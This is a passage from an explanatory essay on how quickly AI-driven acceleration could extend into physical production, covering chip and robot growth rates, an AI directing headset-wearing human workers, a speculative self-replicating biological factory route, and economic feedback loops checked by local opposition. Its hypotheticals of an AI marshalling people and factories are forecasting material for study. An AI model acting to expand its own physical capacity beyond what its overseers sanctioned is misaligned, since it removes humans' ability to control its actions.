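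How long the second step takes depends mainly on how quickly machines can make more machines. The world's stock of AI chips has recently doubled about every seven months, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This is evidence that physical production can grow very fast when buyers will pay high prices. But this growth relied on existing factories and trained workers. The chipmaker TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and didn't begin volume production there until late 2024.

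The number of robots is growing much more slowly. The world's factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, around 9% more than the year before. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 27 years. If AI helped to double the number every year, a tenfold increase would take a little over three years, but mines, motor factories and power supplies would have to grow at the same pace. Few of the existing robots could run a biology experiment, so many of the new ones would have to be a different kind.

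An AI could start sooner by directing people. In the discussion under Davidson's post, one participant mentions workers wearing headsets who carry out an AI's instructions while it learns from what they see. This needs no new factories, and existing laboratories could probably begin within weeks. It would relieve a shortage of skilled workers but not of accelerators or furnaces. Yudkowsky's biological route would be the fastest if it worked, because bacteria can double in twenty minutes. But nobody has designed such a living factory, and the first one might take many rounds of trial and error.

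More capable AI also brings in more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold leaves this loop out, and including it would make self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach. They expect the larger economic loops to run more slowly than the software one. Other people can also block these larger loops, as when local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and about $85 billion worth over three years.
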